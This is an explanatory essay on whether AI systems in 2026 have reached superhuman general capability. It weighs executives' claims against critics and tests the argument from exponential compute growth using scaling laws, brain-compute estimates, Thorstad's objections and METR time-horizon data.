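# Whether AI systems have already reached superhuman general capability, and the argument from exponential progress

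## The claim and its versions

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all fields. For most of the word's history, people used it in forecasts. In 2026, several people who build AI systems or sell the chips that run them began to say that superintelligence, or something near it, had arrived. They often gave the speed of progress as a reason.

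Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the claim most bluntly. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," he wrote on X on 22 November 2026, in a post that GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) reproduces in the original English. He was answering a remark about the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem. Two days before Musk's post, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around Lean, a language for checking proofs by machine, have since verified it. El Cronista (2026) pointed out that Musk did not say which system he meant and offered no evidence in the post.

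Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied within hours that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." He said that no car could drive itself at level 5, meaning without human help in all conditions, even though Musk has billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot can come close to what an untrained 8-year-old does.

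NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collected some of the objections that followed. One reader remarked that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is a good point but a limited one, because 17 years is about 150,000 hours, including sleep, a tiny fraction of billions. Another reader said that self-driving cars already outperform people and carry paying customers. Level 5 is a stricter standard, but a car that doesn't meet it can still drive very well.

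Musk and LeCun could both be right about their examples. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence that a machine, working with a mathematician, has done something no person had managed, while the lack of a level-5 self-driving car is evidence that machines still fall short of ordinary people at driving. Whether either fact bears on "superintelligence" depends on what the speaker is claiming.

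### Four claims

Someone who announces the arrival of "AGI" or "superintelligence" may mean any of these:

- (a) A current system is as generally able as a person.
- (b) Current systems surpass all people in some fields.
- (c) A current system surpasses the best people in nearly all cognitive fields.
- (d) Such a system exists, but its makers have not shown it to the public.

"Generally able" refers to general intelligence, which is ability across many different kinds of cognitive task. An AI system that has it at about the human level is an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions differ on which humans and which tasks to use for comparison. A system that performs above the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks has superhuman general capability. Superintelligence is a stronger claim because it requires outperforming them by a wide margin. So Musk, if we take his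 word in its ordinary sense, claimed more than superhuman general capability.

These claims are easy to confuse, but a system can be superhuman at some tasks without being general, or general without being superhuman. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Conversely, a machine that did every kind of mental work about as well as an average office worker would count as an AGI on many definitions without being the best at anything.

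The claims also call for different evidence. A single contest or proof can show that a machine has beaten everyone at something. Showing general superiority requires results against the best people across the whole range of cognitive work, and enough persistent failures on easy tasks would refute the claim. Outsiders can't test an unseen system, so anyone who believes in one has to argue from indirect evidence, such as the trend among public models. Poor results from the models on sale don't refute that belief.

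### The systems and how people test them

Most of the current argument is about language models. A language model is a program that its developers train to predict the next word in a passage of text. During training, the numbers inside the program are adjusted to improve its predictions over an enormous body of writing. To predict text well, the program has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world that the text describes. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a problem. Claude is a language model, and so is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

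An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software gives it a goal and access to tools such as a web browser. The model then takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court.

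Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The amount of compute also depends on how fast the processors work and for how long.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, comes up constantly in the 2026 debate. It puts a system into a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions, and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all the environments.

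A model always takes such a test with a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the choice of harness can greatly affect the score. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which discards that reasoning after every move. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives both figures and rightly insists that the higher one should always be reported with its caveat.

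### Who has claimed what

People were inferring that AI is superior in general from its skill at a few tasks before the present systems existed. A 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is Superintelligence Here Already?*, based this inference on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. According to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and became superhuman at each of them with less than 24 hours of practice. The forum post concluded that AI had "already far surpassed our own level of intelligence", and promised £250 to charity on behalf of the first person to find a flaw in the argument.

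One commenter answered that AI had done so "only in some domains", and that computers had for decades been better than people at some things, such as arithmetic. A second commenter granted that excelling at three games is more general than excelling at one, but said that superintelligence usually means something far more general. The original writer objected, asking whether we wouldn't all call a human superintelligent if they took up these games and outplayed everyone alive within a couple of weeks.

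If a person were as quick as AlphaZero, we would probably infer that they had other abilities too, because in our long experience of people, that sort of quickness rarely comes alone. But AlphaZero could not read. Its results established that a machine surpassed all people in some fields, not the general superiority the post's writer had claimed.

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the best-known early case for AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They claimed, much more modestly, that the language models of the time had many flaws but had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They based this on what the models could do without direct training for it. Of the four claims, theirs is closest to the first, that a system is as generally able as a person, but it is strictly weaker.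 In setting out Agüera y Arcas's view, Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a model can be general and still rather bad at things. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have since gone further. In a Comment for *Nature*, which Johnson reported on for the university, they argue that AI able to reason, learn and solve problems at levels comparable to humans has already arrived.

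In the autumn of 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "AGI has been achieved internally". He may have been joking, and he retracted the statement a few hours later, as Marcus (2023) recalled in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. The retracted remark is not evidence that AGI had been achieved, but it is an example of a claim about a system the public had not seen. Altman's claim was about AGI, not about a machine that outperforms the best people.

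By 2026 the favoured word was "singularity", which Fortune (2026) defines as the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself and surpasses human intelligence and control. At the end of January, Musk saw "the very early stages" of one in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of its "foothills". By late July, Altman was saying that it had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

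That definition combines a level of ability with a process. AI could be speeding up its own development while remaining worse than people at many tasks, so someone who says "singularity" may be making none of the four claims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew roughly this distinction in remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in systems that still cannot go on learning from experience as people do, and he compared working with them to having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

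Talk of AGI returned when OpenAI launched Astra in September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and that people might later see this model as the moment it happened. He was also careful to define the term loosely, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Altman had just called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

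Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without hedging. "AGI has arrived," he posted on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI and noting that 400,000 more GPUs would come online next. ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces Brockman's reply that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". It is hard to see what test could count against Brockman's claim, because it could refer to any of three models, one of them not yet released.

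Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, and TechSpot titled its article *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His commercial interest is a good reason to give the announcement itself little weight as evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

Brockman and Huang both claimed human-level generality. Neither said in these statements that Astra outdoes the best people at nearly everything, and Huang had earlier dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". However, OpenAI's own charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a higher standard than matching them.

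Musk's November post is therefore the outlier. He was responding to one result in mathematics, but his wording asserts superiority across the board. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, at least tried to argue from mathematics to other fields. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every major academic field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* quotes him as saying that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still separate AI from the best people in every field, and that intelligence no longer does.

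The argument works only if tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, the same for machines as for people, so that a system that can do the hardest tasks can also do the easier ones. LeCun's example of the teenage driver is hard to reconcile with this. So is the "know-how" that Wang sets aside, because it accounts for much of an expert's advantage over a clever newcomer.

Many others share LeCun's doubts. The psychologist Gary Marcus complains that the executives never define their terms, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh said he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the idea that humans and machines are advancing along the same scale. Even Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI research when it was unfashionable, finds that Astra lacks a creative spark.

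### Growth by doubling

Many of these statements cite the speed of progress. In the post, Huang marvelled at going "from ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years" (o1 is an OpenAI model that came between the other two). The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) reported that Musk, at Davos in January 2026, cited "the rate at which AI is progressing" when he predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He had made much the same forecast in March 2024, for 2025. LeCun had also used the 20 hours of driving practice to answer that earlier forecast, according to Numerama's *Elon Musk prédit une IA aussi intelligente qu'un humain dès 2025* (2024).

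They are thinking of exponential progress. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If it starts at N and takes time T to double (its doubling time), it reaches N × 2^(t/T) after time t.

Something that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two years, and 1,024 after five. If it instead gained 1 every six months, it would reach 11 after five years. With doubling, the last six months add 512, slightly more than the previous four and a half years combined.

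That last fact holds at every point on an exponential curve, so to anyone on it, recent growth always looks explosive and earlier growth looks flat. For this reason, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warned in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* against treating the sense of a critical moment as evidence of one.

Another version of the claim is based on the speed of progress. Its proponents argue that if the ability of AI systems grows with the compute behind them and keeps doubling within months, a system that trailed people a year or two ago may have far surpassed them by now, whether or not the public has seen it.

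## From growing computing power to growing ability

Written out in full, the argument from speed has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The computing devoted to AI grows exponentially.
2. Ability rises with computing.
3. The human level is a fixed point on the scale of ability.
4. Growth has been large enough to carry AI past that point.

So superhuman AI exists already, or is about to.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on the dangers of AI, says that investment, hardware quality and software efficiency are all growing exponentially. If effective computing power rose tenfold every year, it says, going from the computing power of one human to that of all humans would take only a decade. The tenfold figure is an illustration, but the arithmetic is right, since ten such steps multiply to ten billion. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, puts more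 weight on cheap computing, which lets developers train larger models for the same money. She concludes that unless something derails the trends, AI will "eventually" outperform people in all areas.

The claim that AI systems will eventually reach superhuman general capability is much easier to defend than the claim that they already have. Showing that they already have requires putting numbers on the premises and assuming that ability can be measured on a single scale, which the writer Kevin Kelly denies. The first premise is much better supported than the second.

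### How fast computing has grown

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea that exponential growth in computing leads to machines that surpass humans. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on his graph, but the points curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year when he wrote.

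His explanation is a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that V = c₁W, so better knowledge gives proportionally better machines, and that dW/dt = c₂V, so better machines add knowledge proportionally faster. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes knowledge grow as a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate grows exponentially.

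The mathematics is sound, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that twice the computing power yields twice as much new knowledge per year. If each discovery takes more computing than the last, the feedback loop weakens, and if it weakens enough, growth is no longer exponential.

Researchers now measure the growth in computing for AI directly, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's theory. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles in just over five months, and the total growth since 2020 is roughly 10,000-fold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 from Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

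This is faster than anything on Kurzweil's graph, but he was measuring speed per dollar. Training compute also grows when companies buy more chips or run them for longer, and neither can keep increasing at the same rate forever. According to Epoch AI, training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027. If they stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

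The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. The leading companies have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the total. A company that raises its training capacity 3.6-fold a year while world capacity grows 2.5-fold doubles its share roughly every two years, and a share can't exceed 100 per cent. Epoch AI expects growth at the top laboratories to be limited to the pace of world production within a few years. It says production could speed up only with dramatic changes to the economy, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

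All this weakens forecasts much more than it weakens the claim that AI has already surpassed humans, because that claim relies on growth that has already happened.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less compute. Researchers treat this saving as if the developer had bought more chips, and multiply it by actual compute to get effective compute. The same organisation earlier estimated the gain from algorithms at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual compute, this means effective compute grows about 12.5-fold a year, doubling every three months or slightly longer. AISafety.info's tenfold illustration is therefore plausible.

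The product is less certain than either of its factors. Researchers measure an algorithmic gain by comparing how much compute an old method and a new one need to reach the same score, and the result can change with the score they pick. A method may also save a lot of compute in large models and almost none in small ones. Effective compute, moreover, measures what goes into a model. Premise 2 is about how much more able the model becomes, and whether a 12.5-fold rise in effective compute makes it 12.5 times as able or 10 per cent more able.

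### One chip against one brain

The oldest way to support premise 2 is to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second and when a computer will match that. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something like its job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s.

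The answer depends heavily on how one scales up. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he earlier scaled up from the retina by neuron count instead of size, and got 10^13.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. By 2005 he was using 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 for one that models every neuron and connection in detail.

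The most thorough estimate comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he judges that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), explains the method he trusts most. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections. If neurons fire between once every ten seconds and once a second, those connections carry about 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

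Carlsmith's central guess is lower than Kurzweil's mainly because he assumes that neurons fire far less often. He also gives a reason to distrust Moravec's starting point. The retina does more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it can anticipate movement. Newer programs that predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Those programs may use more computation than necessary, so the true requirement could be much lower.

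NVIDIA rates an installation of 40,000 of its current Rubin processors at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. That is 4 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Rubin chip ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by size | 10^14 | 40 |
| Carlsmith, central guess | Signals crossing connections | 10^15 | 4 |
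| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, functional | What each brain region does | 10^16 | 0.4 |
| Kurzweil | Calculations in connections | 2 × 10^16 | 0.2 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, detailed | Every neuron and connection | 10^19 | 0.0004 |

An "operation" means slightly different things in different rows, and the chip's figure is a maximum that real programs rarely reach. Still, in every row except the detailed simulation, one chip is either within about a factor of five of the brain or well ahead of it.

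The Rubin chip does much worse on memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100,000 gigabytes. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists 288 gigabytes for the chip. By Moravec's estimates, then, it has 40 times the speed needed to match a brain but only about 1/350 of the memory. Carlsmith assumed enough memory and enough speed in moving data around, and he warns that his figures alone don't establish which real computers would match a person.

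A larger problem is that a chip without software can't do anything a brain does. In modern AI the software comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. For a language model such as Grok 4, training on a single Rubin chip at full speed would take about 4,000 years.

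Kurzweil himself said that brain-level hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". Carlsmith gives the example of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2020 it could already do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 400 times his central guess for the brain, but no one could have used it to do a clerk's job.

We can also compare training with a human lifetime. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, and Grok 4's training used roughly 500 times that. If compute settled the matter, the comparison would already have shown that Grok 4 exceeds any 30-year-old at everything. It obviously shows nothing of the kind, because what a given amount of compute buys depends on the learning method and the data. (One can reply that evolution did much of the brain's training beforehand, which is fair, but it makes the comparison harder to use, not easier.)

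Moravec had better evidence for premise 2 than his calculations about the brain. He had watched robot vision improve as computers got faster. At one million instructions per second, a program could track a white line; at ten million, it could follow complex grey patches; and at a hundred million, it could follow a road on long drives. Researchers were also improving their programs over the same period, so faster hardware doesn't explain all of the progress, but the pattern is what we would expect if premise 2 were true. Language models show the same pattern much more exactly.

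### Scaling laws

Developers judge how well a language model predicts text by its loss, an average penalty per word that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls with compute along a smooth curve. If the developer chooses a sensible model size for each amount of compute, then roughly

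L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C the training compute.

If a developer uses ten times as much compute, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by 11 per cent. With a hundred times as much compute, it falls by 21 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold each year, that would take between eight and nine years, with the loss falling by about 8 per cent a year.

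The scaling law gives only mixed support to an argument about explosive growth. It is good evidence that more compute keeps helping, since the curve held across many orders of magnitude. But under the same law, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute by the same factor again.

Researchers at DeepMind revised the law in 2022. Kaplan's team had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. The DeepMind team found that the model and its training text should grow in about equal proportion, and tested this by training a model called Chinchilla. It had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the company's earlier Gopher, but learned from more than four times as much text, for about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on most tests. The team's formula was

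L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. So the loss has a floor. The last term also means that a developer who runs short of text can't make up for it indefinitely by buying chips.

Even if we knew exactly how far the loss would fall, we wouldn't know what the model would be able to do. Loss averages over every word, and most words are easy to predict, so a model could learn to do long division without the average changing much. Loss also measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, and we can't tell from that whether it is as good as the best physicist.

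Small improvements in reliability at each step can also produce large improvements in success on a whole task, which helps the other side. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step it finishes 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see an ability appear rather suddenly, although reliability at each step had risen gradually, by nine percentage points.

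A modest fall in loss might make a model much more useful, or hardly more useful at all. Premise 2 is right about the direction, since models trained with more compute have done better, other things equal. But the argument depends on how fast ability grows with compute, and scaling laws only describe how fast loss falls.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The claim that AI has slightly surpassed the best people requires much less growth, so most of his objections weaken it less.

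Thorstad begins by arguing that fast growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is unusual, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence. Defenders of the argument from exponential progress have that evidence for computing power, whose growth is documented. For intelligence, they have trends in capability indices and in the length of task a model can finish, but nothing that measures ability as directly as FLOP measure calculation. They therefore still bear the burden of proof for the claim that intelligence will grow this way.

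His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Even Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added large amounts of money and people as each unit of research became 18 times less productive.

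But transistor counts did keep doubling. Falling research productivity slows progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it, and AI might supply the extra effort itself. Some recent evidence suggests that it has begun to. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the dashboard Globaia. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speedup. These estimates are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the trend includes other companies' models. Thorstad would add that new ideas get harder to find whether people or AI systems do the research. He is right, so the dispute is about whether research effort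 will grow fast enough to compensate, and nobody can settle that from first principles.

Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole would run only ten times faster. A single slow step, such as building a power station or waiting for an experiment, can hold up everything else. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that better algorithms can get more out of existing hardware. She cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model competed with OpenAI's reasoning models of the time after training that allegedly cost less than $6 million. One could also reply that a tenfold speedup, though short of an explosion, could easily be enough to carry AI past the best human experts.

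Computing power also faces physical limits. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, that denser circuits get hotter, and that chip factories cost billions. Many forecasters think Moore's law is over or soon will be. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes it still holds, and gives the doubling time as one year rather than the usual two. Her argument doesn't depend on Moore's law, because AI developers kept training compute growing by buying many more chips. Money and electricity limit this approach, as the figures on chip supply show, but they did not prevent the 10,000-fold growth since 2020.

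Thorstad's last objection is to premise 2. Even where computing power has grown exponentially, he argues, performance has grown at best linearly. He cites a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He interprets scaling laws the same way, because they show less than proportional returns on compute and allow several inputs to act as bottlenecks.

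Chess is the clearest case. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, shows the Elo ratings of chess programs rising in an almost straight line for over 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time. In the post's hypothetical, designing better machines is similar, and intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. Growth would then be barely faster than linear, with no intelligence explosion.

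I find this the most damaging of the five, but there are two good replies. One is that whether growth looks like a straight line depends on the scale. A 100-point Elo lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Without a natural unit of intelligence, we can't say which is the "real" growth.

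The other reply is that linear growth is enough to cross a threshold. Chess programs improved steadily, reached the world champion's level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and kept improving. But if ability grows by the same amount with each doubling of compute, we can't quickly infer from "compute has doubled 13 times since 2020" that "AI must be far beyond us by now". Thirteen doublings bring 13 equal steps, and whether that is enough depends on how far away the human level was and how big the steps are.

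### When curves flatten

Many things that grow exponentially for a while turn out to be following an S-curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard equation is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K),

where x is the quantity, r its initial growth rate and K its ceiling. When x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, x still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling it grows at 90 per cent of it. Only around halfway, where the rate has dropped by half, does the slowdown become hard to miss.

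Thorstad's example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity this year, in 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This is a strong objection to extending the AI curve for decades based on its past growth. But the equation is just as much a problem for sceptics who say the curve will soon flatten. If early growth contains almost no information about the ceiling, it can't show that the ceiling is low. The ceiling might also be well above the best human performance, as it is in chess.

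In 2001, Kurzweil agreed that any one technology follows an S-curve, but argued that when the curve flattens, people switch to another technology. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and something else to take over. Moravec adds that engineers in the mid-1970s wrote many articles explaining why circuits could not shrink much further, and that progress then sped up.

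That impressive record doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, around 2023. Carlsmith's figures for 2020 include a chip that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP per second, so reaching Kurzweil's target would have taken a 2,000-fold improvement in three years. Doubling every year would have given only an eightfold improvement. The price of computing kept falling, but much more slowly than his double exponential required.

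In language models, the switch Kurzweil described has arguably happened once already. Until about 2024, developers got most of their gains by training larger models on more text. Since then they have relied on two further methods, both used in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. One is reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. The other is letting the model reason at length before it replies, which uses more compute on each question. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that when OpenAI announced o3, three months after releasing o1, the score on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from 2 to 25 per cent. No plausible growth in ordinary training compute over three months would explain such a jump, and the older scaling laws, which concern text prediction, did not forecast it.

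Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, because the model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from about five million games against itself. This works when clear rules determine the result, as they do in Go, in proofs and often in programming. It is harder to use for something like a business plan, which may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people disagree about why.

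Part of the early speed is also a one-off. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, the compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. Longer reasoning has a similar limit, since answering a question with a thousand times more reasoning costs roughly a thousand times more.

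## From measured trends to a crossed threshold

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about ability itself: that the human level is a fixed point on a scale, and that growth has been large enough to carry AI past it. Testing them requires a scale that includes people. METR built the best-known one, which ranks AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week.

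### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks using the same instructions it gives the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, with about four human attempts at each. METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate of the time.

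Next, each model makes six attempts at every task, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and it drops by β each time the task doubles in length. At 50 per cent the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂ t = α/β. That value of t is the time horizon.

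Suppose α is 3.5 and β is 0.5. Then log₂ t is 7, and the 50 per cent horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For 80 per cent success the odds must be 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. So log₂ t is (3.5 − 1.39)/0.5, or about 4.2, and the 80 per cent horizon is about 19 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

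### The trend since GPT-4

| Model | Date | Task length at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours |

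Most of these figures appear in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Astra figure is second-hand. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) takes it from The Information's account of METR's November update.

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

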